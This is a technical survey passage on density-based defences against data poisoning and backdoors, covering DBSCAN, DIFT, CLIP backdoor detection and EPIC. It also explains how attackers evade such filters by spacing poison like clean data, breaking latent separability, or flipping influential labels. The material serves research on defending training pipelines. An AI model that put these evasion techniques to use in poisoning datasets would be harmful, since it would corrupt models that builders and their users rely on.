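Breunig and colleagues prove that for a point deep inside a cluster, LOF lies between *r* and 1/*r*, where *r* is the smallest reach distance in the cluster divided by the largest. Points deep inside an evenly spaced cluster therefore score about 1, however tight the cluster is. A high-density filter has to distinguish unusually tight clusters from ordinary ones, so it needs the plain distance *d*ₖ rather than LOF.

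The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) omits the smoothing and averages *d*ₖ(*x*)/*d*ₖ(*o*) over the neighbours, which gives 12.75 for the rare value. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each of these ratios to the power of the local intrinsic dimensionality at *o*, a measure of how fast the number of points grows as a sphere around *o* expands. SLOF in effect sets this exponent to 1 for every dataset, which is the dimensionality of a line. If a point's *k*-th neighbour is twice as far away, the region around the point is half as dense on a line, but only about a thousandth as dense in ten dimensions.

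DBSCAN finds whole clusters instead of scoring single examples. Rodriguez and Laio (2014), in *Clustering by fast search and find of density peaks*, describe it as choosing a density threshold, discarding the points below it as noise, and treating each separate dense region as a cluster. It has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum count *N*. A point *x* is a core point if

number of points within ε of *x*, including *x* itself, ≥ *N*.

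Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster, and other points within ε of a core point join its cluster as border points. With *N* = 3 and ε = 0.15, the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are core points, and 0.0 and 0.4 are border points. The second group follows the same pattern, and the rare value is noise. Testing for a core point is the same as applying a cut-off to *d*ₖ with *k* = *N* − 1, so DBSCAN links points into clusters but adds no new measure of density.

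Rodriguez and Laio proposed density-peak clustering as an alternative that needs no noise threshold. It gives each point *i* two numbers:

ρᵢ = number of other points closer to *i* than a chosen distance *d*꜀

δᵢ = distance from *i* to the nearest point with a higher ρ.

If a point has the highest ρ, its δ is its distance to the farthest point. Cluster centres have a high ρ and a high δ, because they lie in dense regions, far from any point in a denser one. Outliers have a low ρ and a high δ. As a rule of thumb, Rodriguez and Laio choose *d*꜀ so that the average point has 1 to 2% of the dataset as neighbours. Eleven points are too few for that rule, so the following table uses *d*꜀ = 0.25.

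| Values | *d*₂ | Local density | LOF | ρ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 5.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.67 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 5.1, 5.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.25 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.0, 0.4, 5.0, 5.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 11 | 0 | 1.6 |

Every measure singles out 2.0, so a more elaborate formula would not have saved the rare example.

### Self-training along density peaks

Self-training can use density to decide which examples to label first. *Self-training semi-supervised classification based on density peaks of data* (Wu, Shang and colleagues, 2018) links every point to its nearest neighbour with a higher ρ. The classifier first trains on the labelled set. It then labels the points that the labelled points link to, adds them to the labelled set and retrains, repeating until it reaches the peaks. After that, it labels the points that link to those already labelled.

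If 0.0 is the only labeled example in its group, the classifier labels 0.1 and then 0.2, the peak. It then moves outward from the peak, labeling 0.3, 0.4, and finally 2.0. The rare example, 2.0, stays in the data but gets its label last, when the classifier has more labeled examples to learn from.

With a tenth of the training data labelled, the method raised accuracy on a dataset of banknotes from 97.8% to 98.8% for a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes. On Waveform, whose classes overlap heavily, the method reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 79.9% to 78.0%. Changing the distance *d*꜀ had little effect as long as the average point had between 1% and 20% of the data as neighbours.

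The method has no filter for wrong pseudo-labels. Wei, Yang and Qiu (2020), in *Improving self-training with density peaks of data and cut edge weight statistic*, added a check of each label against its neighbours, much like SETRED's. *A Parameter-Free Self-Training Algorithm for Dual Choice Strategy* describes two other methods based on the original. STDPNF, from 2019, adds a local noise filter with no parameters to tune, and STDPNaN, from 2021, uses natural neighbours, which are found without fixing their number in advance.

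Density peaks and the added filters address different errors, since the peaks determine the order of labelling and the filters check the resulting labels. Neither step checks for poisoned data. Both are weakest where classes overlap, because a point's nearest denser neighbour may belong to another class, and even a correctly labelled point may have many neighbours with different labels.

### Opposite assumptions about poison

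A low-density filter removes isolated examples, on the assumption that poison is rare and unlike anything else in the data. A high-density filter removes tight clusters, on the assumption that poisoned examples resemble one another, usually because they share a trigger. Published experiments support both assumptions, and which one holds depends largely on how many poisoned examples the filter processes at once.

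A tight clump of *m* poisoned examples, far from everything else, can look crowded or isolated, depending on *k* and on whether the filter compares the whole dataset or only a sample of it. Each example in the clump has *m* − 1 poisoned neighbours close by. If *k* is at most *m* − 1, the *k*-th neighbour is one of these and the density is high. For larger *k*, the *k*-th neighbour is a distant clean example and the density is low.

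*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) applies a low-density filter to the training data for CLIP, a network that learns by matching web images to their captions. A typical attack adds a small patch to some of the images and gives them captions about bananas. The trained network then identifies any image with the patch as a banana.

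A high-density filter would usually miss the poisoned images, even though their embeddings were close to one another and far from clean ones, because the team computed densities within random batches of 1,024 images. When one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a poisoned image has a 90% chance of being the only poisoned one in its batch, so its neighbours are all clean and distant. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a batch contains about one poisoned image on average, still far fewer than the *k* = 16 that they use to illustrate the method.

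Huang and colleagues also report that detection works at poisoning rates of up to 10%. This is hard to explain if *k* = 16 and the batches are the same, because each batch would contain about a hundred poisoned images. In their own measurements, *d*ₖ for poisoned images falls steeply as the poisoning rate rises.

The scores were tested using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on 2.3 million captioned images. The table gives the AUROC.

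| Attack | ResNet-50, *d*ₖ | ResNet-50, SLOF | Transformer, *d*ₖ | Transformer, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the image | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.692 | 0.715 |
| Second image blended in | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.783 | 0.862 |
| Targeted poisoning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.985 |

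DAO scored almost the same as SLOF on the ResNet-50, so correcting for dimension helped little there. Anti-backdoor learning scored between 0.28 and 0.64 on the same network. The weakest results in the table are for patches on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target. This attack most resembles poisoning an unlabelled pool with images that truly belong to the target class. But the attack succeeded only 19% of the time on the transformer, so there may not have been much of a backdoor to detect.

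Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of the data with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. The attack success rate fell below 1% for most attacks and slightly above 1% for two, and clean accuracy hardly changed. For the patch attack, they removed about 230,000 images, of which at most 230 were poisoned, so the filter's precision was at most 0.1%. Removing 1% of the data was enough against the patch, and removing 5% was enough against the other triggers.

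### DBSCAN as a high-density filter

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the high-density filter for contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning, which trains on unlabelled data alone. An encoder network learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar embeddings, usually while keeping the embeddings of different images apart. A developer can then train a small classifier on those embeddings.

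In an encoder trained on a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, images with the trigger formed by far the tightest cluster. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between them was 0, compared with at least 0.56 for every clean class. Li and colleagues ran DBSCAN on the embeddings, removed the densest clusters, and retrained. They set ε to 0.3 by computing each image's average distance to its *N* nearest neighbours, sorting the results, and finding the sharpest bend in the curve. The table also gives the number of poisoned images that remain, calculated from the 50,000 training images.

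| Poisoning rate | *N* | Poison caught | Clean lost | Poisoned images left | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 100 | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 59.8% | 78.1% |

The share of poisoned images a filter catches is a poor guide to whether the attack still works. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the filter caught 97.8% of them, but the remaining 55 were enough for an attack success rate of 59.8%. The stricter density requirement, *N* = 100, kept the clean data but missed the edges of the poisoned cluster. With *N* = 30, the filter removed about 5,000 clean images, and accuracy was less than two points lower than with *N* = 100.

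OPTICS, a related clustering method that is less sensitive to its settings, caught 99.6% of the poison at a 1% poisoning rate without losing any clean images. It took 1.5 hours, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) also uses DBSCAN, but one class at a time and with a small clean validation set. An unlabelled pool has no class labels, so a builder would have to divide it using pseudo-labels.

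### DIFT

DIFT (density-based identification and fine-tuning) adds several checks to the high-density filter and runs it during training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) designed it to protect contrastive encoders, which are self-supervised, but one of its steps is semi-supervised. As in the attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the poison consists of target-class images with a trigger added.

The paper includes a theorem to explain why poisoned images form a clump. It sets an upper bound on the distance between two embeddings, which falls as the share of poison rises and as the trigger makes images more alike. But some terms in the bound remain no matter how strong the trigger is, and the bound grows with the number of training steps. The measured distances are therefore better evidence for the clump than the theorem.

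DIFT works as follows:

1. **Density ranking.** After each pass over the data, compute all the embeddings and find *d*ₖ for each one with a fast approximate search. The examples with the highest 1/*d*ₖ become candidates.
2. **Comparison with clean anchors.** Take ten images per class that are known to be clean. For each candidate *x*, compute the average distance to the ten anchors of every class and keep the smallest of these averages:

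   MinDist(*x*) = minimum over classes *c* of (1/10) Σⱼ |*x* − *a*(*c*, *j*)|,

   where *a*(*c*, *j*) is the embedding of anchor *j* of class *c*. A clean image from a crowded region should be close to the anchors of its own class, while a poisoned one should be far from all of them.
3. **Mixture fit.** Fit two bell curves to the MinDist values and keep the candidates that belong to the curve with the larger distances.
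4. **Intersection across checkpoints.** Keep only the candidates flagged in earlier passes as well, and continue until the set stops changing.
5. **Label spreading.** Label the remaining candidates as poison and the anchors as clean, leave everything else unlabelled, and run the propagation method by Zhou and colleagues, Local and Global Consistency. Every example that ends up with the poison label is flagged.
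6. **Fine-tuning.** Train the encoder briefly on the flagged examples to spread them apart, then remove them and complete the training on the rest.

The middle steps are deliberately strict, to avoid flagging clean images, and they miss some of the poison, especially at the edges of the clump. Label spreading recovers those examples because they lie close to the ones already flagged. The loss in the last step is

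−(1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) Σ √(|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|² + ε) + (λ/*n*) Σ |*x*ᵢ|²,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of the *n* flagged examples and the second over the examples themselves. Here ε is only a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The first term falls as the examples move apart, and the second stops them from moving apart forever. For two examples at *x* and −*x* on a line, the loss is roughly −2*x* + λ*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 1/λ, so they settle at a distance of 2/λ.

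DIFT fine-tunes the encoder because the encoder has already learned the backdoor by the time DIFT finds the poisoned data. Without fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, one of the three contrastive methods tested. Some contrastive methods also train a second copy of the encoder, so DIFT copies the fine-tuned weights to it. DIFT then resets the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, to its initial value.

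Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared DIFT with two defences by Li and colleagues: DBSCAN followed by retraining, and the same with pruning added. Pruning deletes the parts of the network that seem most sensitive to small changes in the input. All the defences were tested against CTRL, an attack that hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent.

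| Dataset and method | No defence | DBSCAN | DBSCAN and pruning | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 87.4 / 99.0 | 87.0 / 47.4 | 86.0 / 13.1 | 87.0 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 82.5 / 97.8 | 80.4 / 51.9 | 78.3 / 14.6 | 80.5 / 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 83.4 / 98.4 | 80.1 / 52.4 | 78.4 / 27.7 | 83.2 / 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 49.4 / 96.2 | 47.9 / 74.7 | 46.1 / 35.3 | 48.1 / 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 46.1 / 95.9 | 44.0 / 65.6 | 42.1 / 29.8 | 45.4 / 0.0 |
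| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 48.9 / 96.0 | 47.8 / 63.0 | 45.9 / 33.4 | 47.9 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 50.2 / 49.1 | 46.0 / 37.1 | 45.1 / 19.2 | 45.9 / 5.3 |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo | 48.8 / 67.1 | 45.1 / 48.8 | 42.5 / 27.7 | 45.5 / 5.2 |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 49.0 / 53.8 | 44.5 / 41.6 | 42.8 / 22.3 | 44.6 / 3.6 |

DIFT had the lowest attack success rate in every row and usually lost less accuracy than the other defences, although it lost between 3 and 5 points on ImageNet-100. The detection results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 explain much of this. DIFT detected a low share of the poison before label spreading and a high share afterwards, but with lower precision in some cases.

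The comparison probably understates how well DBSCAN can work. Its attack success rate of 47.4% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR is close to the 43.8% that Li and colleagues got with *N* = 100, and well above the 13.3% they got with *N* = 30. With pruning added, the two papers report 13.1% and 12.6%, and Li and colleagues chose *N* = 100 there to imitate a badly set filter. A well-tuned DBSCAN might therefore come much closer to DIFT, but a builder who doesn't know which images are poisoned has no easy way to tune it.

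The second step is also in some tension with Li and colleagues' finding that, across several network designs, poisoned images mix with clean images of the target class in embedding space. If they mix, a poisoned image should be fairly close to that class's anchors. But in the example that Zhu, Jin and colleagues plot, SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the MinDist values of poisoned and clean candidates separate well, so poisoned images may mix with the class as a whole and still occupy a distinct spot. Anyone using DIFT on other data would need to check this, for instance by planting their own trigger.

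DIFT needs far fewer anchors than the 5% of clean data that many defences require, which would be 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. But a builder with only 40 labels would have to supply 60 more, so DIFT would use more labelled images than the classifier does. None of these experiments trained a semi-supervised classifier. FixMatch's pseudo-labels pull the embeddings of a class together, which might merge the poison with the target class and weaken both the density ranking and the comparison with anchors.

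### Choosing the embedding

All three teams took embeddings from a network that had trained on the poison. This is the opposite of the advice for wrong labels, because a trigger becomes detectable in the embeddings once the network has learned it. A network that has never trained on the trigger may place a deer with a faint pattern among the other deer, where its density would be ordinary. A public foundation model is therefore a sensible choice for finding out-of-place images, but it may miss triggers.

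Relying on the poisoned network has its own weakness. The attacker's data helps shape the embeddings that the filter measures, so the attacker may be able to make poisoned examples look ordinary.

The network used for detection can differ from the final classifier. Because the ResNet-50 gave clearer scores than the transformer, Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any network on the cleaned data.

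### Setting *k* and the cut-off

Choosing *k* means guessing the number of poisoned examples. *k* must be smaller than the size of the clump for a high-density filter, and at least that size for a low-density filter. Huang and colleagues found that their results hardly changed with *k*, probably because at low poisoning rates nearly any *k* exceeds the number of poisoned images in a batch. A builder who doesn't know how many examples the attacker poisoned can compute *d*ₖ for several values of *k* over the whole dataset. A clump of 200 examples would cause a sudden jump in distance between the 199th neighbour and the 200th.

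Cut-offs have a similar problem, because most rules for setting them flag something even when nothing is wrong. Removing the top 10% removes 10% of a clean pool too. The mixture fit in DIFT will also divide clean candidates into two groups, although requiring the same result at several checkpoints should reduce the damage. A fixed distance avoids this but doesn't carry over to another network, because that network's embeddings may be on a different scale.

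### Computing cost

Comparing every pair in a pool of 50,000 images takes about 1.25 billion distance calculations, which is manageable. For 2.3 million images, it takes about 2.6 trillion. Comparing images only within batches of 1,024 reduces that to about 1.2 billion, but it also changes which images count as isolated. DIFT instead uses an approximate search over the whole dataset, which occasionally misses a neighbour.

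Filtering takes much less computation than training. Huang and colleagues scored their dataset in 15 minutes on four graphics processors, while anti-backdoor learning took 4.1 hours on the same hardware. Training the network that supplies the embeddings took about 100 processor hours, and retraining on the filtered data takes about as long.

### Near-duplicates

Scraped pools contain many copies of the same image, such as logos and placeholder pictures. If an example has at least *k* exact copies, *d*ₖ is zero and its density is infinite. Adding two copies of 2.0 to the eleven-value example would change 2.0 from the most isolated value to the densest. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different positions, which solves the problem for exact copies. Resized or recompressed copies have slightly different embeddings, so the builder also has to choose a distance below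 which two images count as one.

Merging the copies before filtering removes false alarms, but a group of near-duplicates can be harmful. Among the images with the highest outlier scores, Huang and colleagues found pictures of a birthday cake that appear 798 times in the dataset with the same caption, though nobody is known to have planted them. The team recovered a pattern from their own network that made it classify 92.4% of test images as the cake, and a similar pattern did the same for 98.9% of images in a publicly released model.

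The 798 cake images make up about 0.03% of the data, so most batches contain none or one, and the low-density filter treats them as isolated. Across the whole dataset, they would probably form one of the tightest clumps. A person reviewing flagged images would also have much less work with a clump than with the same number of scattered outliers, because looking at a few of the cakes is enough to decide about all 798.

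## Poisoned points that crowd together or sit among normal data

A low-density filter removes only isolated poison, so an attacker who expects one can plant several examples close together. A high-density filter catches these if they are closer together than clean examples are, but the attacker can match the spacing of clean data to pass both filters. Poison that lies among clean examples also passes both.

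### Adding poison to the eleven-value example

The eleven clean values consist of two groups, 0.0 to 0.4 and 5.0 to 5.4, and one rare value at 2.0. The low-density filter again uses *k* = 2 and a cut-off of 0.5.

Suppose an attacker adds 2.60, 2.61 and 2.62. Each has the other two as its nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.01 or 0.02 and the low-density filter keeps it. The filter still removes the rare clean value, although that value's score has fallen from 1.7 to 0.61 because its nearest neighbours are now poisoned. A high-density filter with a floor of 0.05 removes only the three poisoned values, since no clean value scores below 0.1.

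The attacker can get around the floor by using 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8 instead. The table gives the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour in each case.

| Values | *k* = 2, poison at 2.60, 2.61, 2.62 | *k* = 2, poison at 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 | *k* = 3, poison at 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 0.01–0.02 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Rare clean value | 0.61 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Two clean groups | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 |

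With *k* = 2, the more widely spaced poison gets the same scores as the clean groups and passes both filters. The local outlier factor doesn't help, because the poison's scores fall between 0.88 and 1.33 at either spacing, close to those of the clean groups. With *k* = 3, each poisoned value has only two poisoned neighbours, and its third-nearest neighbour is the rare value. The low-density filter then removes both the poison and the rare value.

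To catch an isolated poisoned group, *k* must be at least as large as the group, but this also puts clean groups of that size at risk. If the attacker adds five values, from 2.6 to 3.0, the builder needs *k* = 5. Each clean group also has five members, so the fifth-nearest neighbour of each of their values lies outside the group, at least 1.6 away. The filter now removes all sixteen values. In a pool of 50,000 images, catching a clump of 100 poisoned ones would require *k* = 100, which endangers any isolated clean group of up to 100 images, such as photos of a rare breed of horse.

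### Five filters against 3% poison

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested whether poison designed to pass filters can do serious damage. They trained linear classifiers, mainly support vector machines, on two-class problems. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and adds poison equal to 3% of the training data. The attacker chooses both the features and the labels of the poisoned examples to raise the error rate on ordinary test data.

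The defender scores every example with one of five filters, removes the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and trains on the rest. In the table, *x* is an example with label *y*, and *μ*(*y*) is the average of all examples with that label.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Class-centre distance | Distance from *x* to *μ*(*y*) |
| Slab | Size of (*μ*(1) − *μ*(2))·(*x* − *μ*(*y*)), which measures distance from the class centre only along the line between the two centres |
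| Loss | Loss of *x* under a classifier trained on all the data, poison included |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Length of the part of *x* that lies outside the main directions of variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance from *x* to its 5th nearest neighbour |

Koh and colleagues developed three attacks. They tested each filter separately and judged each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most. The next table gives the highest error rates they report for 3% poison.

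| Dataset | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, spam detection | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish, photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

On Enron, adding about 124 emails raised the error rate from 3% to 24%. The attack also needs little computing power. One of the three methods reached an error rate of 17% after 27 seconds on two processor cores.

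The two image datasets were much harder to damage. Earlier work had shown that the class-centre and slab filters together limit the damage any attacker can do to them at low poisoning rates. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text datasets are more vulnerable because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate with a linear boundary, but they leave the question open.

### Why crowding defeats only some filters

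Six identical or nearly identical poisoned examples are enough to pass the nearest-neighbour filter with *k* = 5, because each has five others close to it. Crowding also helps poisoned examples pass the SVD and loss filters, because both learn from data that includes the poison. A large group of similar examples can pull the main directions of variation towards itself, which lowers its SVD score. The classifier is also more likely to fit the group well, and so give its examples a low loss, because fitting one of them means fitting them all.

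Koh and colleagues prove that crowding poisoned points together need not weaken an attack. If an attacker can produce a certain two-class support vector machine or logistic regression classifier with *n* poisoned points that pass the filter, the attacker can produce the same classifier with at most *n* copies of two distinct points, one from each class. This works because training depends on the sum of the examples' gradients, so copies of one well-chosen point can replace many different points. The theorem allows fractional copies and assumes that the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class, which means that every point on the line between two accepted points of a class is also accepted. In practice the region shifts when the poison changes, though usually in the attacker's favour.

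Removing exact duplicates is not much of a defence, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

Crowding is less effective against the class-centre filter because its score depends on the average of a whole class. If poison makes up 3% of a class and every poisoned point lies at a distance *r* from the clean centre, the poison can move the centre by at most 0.03*r*. Each poisoned point is then still at least 0.97*r* from the new centre, however tightly the points crowd together. The slab filter resists crowding for the same reason.

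The attacker therefore has to stay within the accepted distance from the centre. Koh and colleagues use optimisation to search the region that the class-centre and slab filters accept for the positions that raise the test error most. No single point there has a large effect, but if poisoned points make up 3% of the data and all push the class boundary in the same direction, they can move it a long way. The class-centre filter still matters, because without it the attacker could place points arbitrarily far away and change the classifier at will. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters did almost nothing to weaken the attacks.

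To get past the loss filter, the attacker must also choose a bad classifier, one with a high test error but a low training error, and then use only poison that this classifier fits well. When the attacker skipped this step, the loss filter held the error rate on Enron to 10.0%. The loss filter also limited the damage considerably when the defender trained the classifier differently from how the attacker expected, for instance with only one pass over the data. Such changes in training did not make the other filters much more effective.

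Stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small, generally increased the test error in attacks on the class-centre filter, although a builder might hope it would limit the poison's influence. A more restricted classifier has more difficulty fitting the clean and poisoned examples at the same time.

### What carries over to an unlabelled pool

These experiments used supervised learning with linear classifiers, and the attacker set the labels. Someone who plants examples in an unlabelled pool can't choose their labels, so the error rates don't apply to that setting. The theorem doesn't apply either, since it covers only simple classifiers whose training has a single best solution. Koh and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would work on deep networks.

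The weakness of neighbour filters carries over to unlabelled data, because the distance between two embeddings doesn't depend on a label. An attacker can upload many slightly different copies of one image, and almost any network will give them similar embeddings. Matching the spacing of clean data takes more knowledge, because someone who uploads photographs controls only the pixels and has to predict how the builder's network will represent them, whereas Koh's attacker chooses the features directly. A high-density filter should therefore catch a careless attacker but may miss one who can practise on a similar network, which public foundation models make easier.

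The class-centre and slab filters need labels, so in an unlabelled pool they would have to use pseudo-labels. They would then compare a poisoned image with the centre of the class the model guessed, which is often the class the image most resembles. The loss filter would be even weaker. FixMatch accepts only pseudo-labels with a probability of at least 0.95, so the loss on the light copy of an accepted image is at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, whether the image is clean or poisoned.

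A clump of poisoned points far from all other data may never receive a confident pseudo-label, or may receive one the attacker doesn't want. So poisoned points in the unlabelled pool usually have to be close enough to labelled or confidently classified examples to take on their label, for example by forming a path between two classes.

### Poison that overlaps clean data in embedding space

Poisoned points spaced like clean data may still lie in a separate region, where comparing them with known clean images, as in DIFT, could expose them. An attacker can also remove this separation by making poisoned and clean examples overlap.

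Many defences rely on latent separability, the assumption that a network trained on poisoned data gives poisoned and clean examples clearly different embeddings. The assumption fails when the two overlap, but it is reasonable for most backdoor attacks. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found this separation across a varied set of attacks, then designed new ones to avoid it.

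In a simple backdoor attack, every training image with the trigger has the target label. The network can classify these images by the trigger alone, so it need not represent much else in them. Qi and colleagues add more images with the trigger but keep their correct labels. A truck with the trigger may now be labelled "deer" or "truck", so the trigger no longer determines the label, and the network presumably has to use more of the image. They also apply the trigger differently in training than at test time, which makes the embeddings of the poisoned images more varied. Their attacks bypassed existing defences based on latent separability and still had a high success rate, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

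Part of this attack would be easy in an unlabelled pool. If the attacker uploads trucks with a faint trigger, a model that has not yet learned the backdoor will probably label them "truck". But the attacker can't label other trucks "deer", and would have to add the trigger to real deer instead. It is uncertain whether the two kinds of image together would produce both a working backdoor and overlapping embeddings, since Qi and colleagues designed their attacks for training data with supplied labels.

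DBSCAN caught most of the poison in contrastive encoders even though the poison mixed with clean images of the target class, so overlap alone doesn't defeat a high-density filter. To evade the filter, the poison also has to be spread out enough that clean examples lie between the poisoned ones. The varied embeddings that Qi and colleagues aim for would help spread it out.

According to *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025), recent strong attacks easily break the separation between clean and poisoned embeddings. The paper proposes detecting poison by the influence of training examples instead. Because a network computes a new representation at each layer, poison that overlaps clean data in the last hidden layer may be separate in an earlier one. Computing local density at several layers takes little compute compared with training, but each additional filter also flags some clean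 examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without some assumption about how the data is structured, no filter can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. If a small yellow mark appears only in pictures of deer, an attacker may have added it, or it may be a tag that wildlife researchers put on the animals. Either way, the classifier learns to associate the mark with deer. The repeated birthday cake in the data Huang and colleagues examined is a real example of this ambiguity.

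Every filter for backdoors therefore depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees from that assumption. The guarantees don't cover a backdoor that is weaker than some natural feature.

### Changed labels in graph-based classifiers

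An attacker who can change the supplied labels doesn't need to add or alter any images. The images keep their positions in embedding space, so their density scores don't change, and a density-based filter can't detect the attack at any setting.

Poisoning can do extreme damage when labels are few. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* reports a test on a two-class version of MNIST with 50,000 training images, 50 of them labelled. Changing two well-chosen labels raised the error rate to about 50%, no better than guessing.

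Franci and colleagues propose a fast way to choose which labels to change. Label propagation gives every unlabelled example *i* a direct link of strength *e*ᵢⱼ from each labelled example *j*, and closer pairs have stronger links. A labelled example dominates an unlabelled one if it accounts for more than half of the total strength. The attack computes

MIR(*j*) = number of unlabelled examples *i* for which *e*ᵢⱼ / Σ *e*ᵢₗ > 0.5,

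where the sum runs over all labelled examples *l*, and changes the labels with the highest MIR (major influence range). For example, if three labelled images contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the strength for one unlabelled image, the first dominates. In a two-class problem, changing its label will usually change the guess for the unlabelled image, whatever the other two labels are. The method ignores influence that travels through other unlabelled examples, which makes it fast but approximate.

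The attacker needs to know the examples and their labels but not which graph-based method the builder uses. The table gives the share of unlabelled examples that label propagation misclassified when 5% of the data had labels.

| Dataset | Number of labels | No labels changed | 5% changed | 10% changed | 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 650 | 1.3% | 16.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% |
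| CIFAR-10, cats and ships | 500 | 19.1% | 33.6% | 53.1% | 66.3% |
| RCV1, text | 1,012 | 11.7% | 22.2% | 29.4% | 42.4% |

On MNIST, changing about 32 labels raised the error rate from 1.3% to 16.2%. Changing a fifth of the labels on CIFAR-10 made the classifier clearly worse than guessing. Random label errors did much less damage in Afonso and Berton's experiments on Digit1, which is also an easy two-class dataset.

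A larger labelled set protects the classifier only if the attacker can't change more labels as the set grows. Changing 5% of 3,250 labels on MNIST still raised the error rate to 17.5%, but that was about 160 labels, compared with 32 in the smaller set.

Ordinary classifiers trained on the guessed labels also became less accurate. With 20% of the 650 labels on MNIST changed, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) misclassified 40.9% of new images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose about half as fast with the propagation method by Zhou and colleagues as with label propagation that keeps the supplied labels fixed.

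The labels this attack targets are also hard to check with the leave-one-out filter. A label has a high MIR if many unlabelled examples but few other labels are close to it. The filter relies only on those other labels, so it has the least evidence for checking the labels that do the most harm when wrong. Rechecking the labels with the highest MIR by hand avoids this problem.

### Looking for isolated gradients

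Poisoned examples that look ordinary in embedding space may still have an unusual effect on training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents a defence based on this, called Effective Poison Identification (EPIC). EPIC removes examples whose gradients lie in low-density regions, meaning that they push the network's weights in a direction no similar example shares.

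EPIC mainly addresses targeted poisoning in which the attacker alters correctly labelled images so slightly that people don't notice. For the attack to work, training on these images must have nearly the same effect as training on the target with the attacker's label. In terms of gradients,

gradient for the target with the attacker's label ≈ average gradient for the poisoned images with their own labels.

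Only some poisoned images contribute much to this match, because small changes to the pixels can't move every image's gradient far enough. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest subset of the 500 poisoned images that still made an attack succeed. That subset was only 8% of the images, or 40, when they trained the whole network from scratch. It rose to about 90% when they trained only the last layer on fixed embeddings, because the attacker then has to match far fewer numbers.

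The effective poisoned images start out as different pictures, and their gradients move away from their class along different paths. The gradients can differ widely because only their average has to match the target's gradient. They become isolated after a few passes over the data, before the attack takes effect. In embedding space, the same images may lie within their own class, within the target's class or between the two, depending on the stage of training. Filters that removed the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence missed many of these images and removed more clean data.

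EPIC works as follows:

1. Train the network normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 passes over the data.
2. For every example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer. This is much cheaper than computing the full gradient and captures most of the variation.
3. In each class, choose a set of representative examples, called medoids, so that the other examples have a medoid with a similar gradient. Medoids make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. EPIC adds them one at a time, each time choosing the example that most reduces the total distance between gradients and their nearest medoids.
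4. Assign every example to the nearest medoid in its class.
5. Remove each medoid to which no other example was assigned, and continue training on the rest.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at regular intervals, every 10 passes in a training run of 200.

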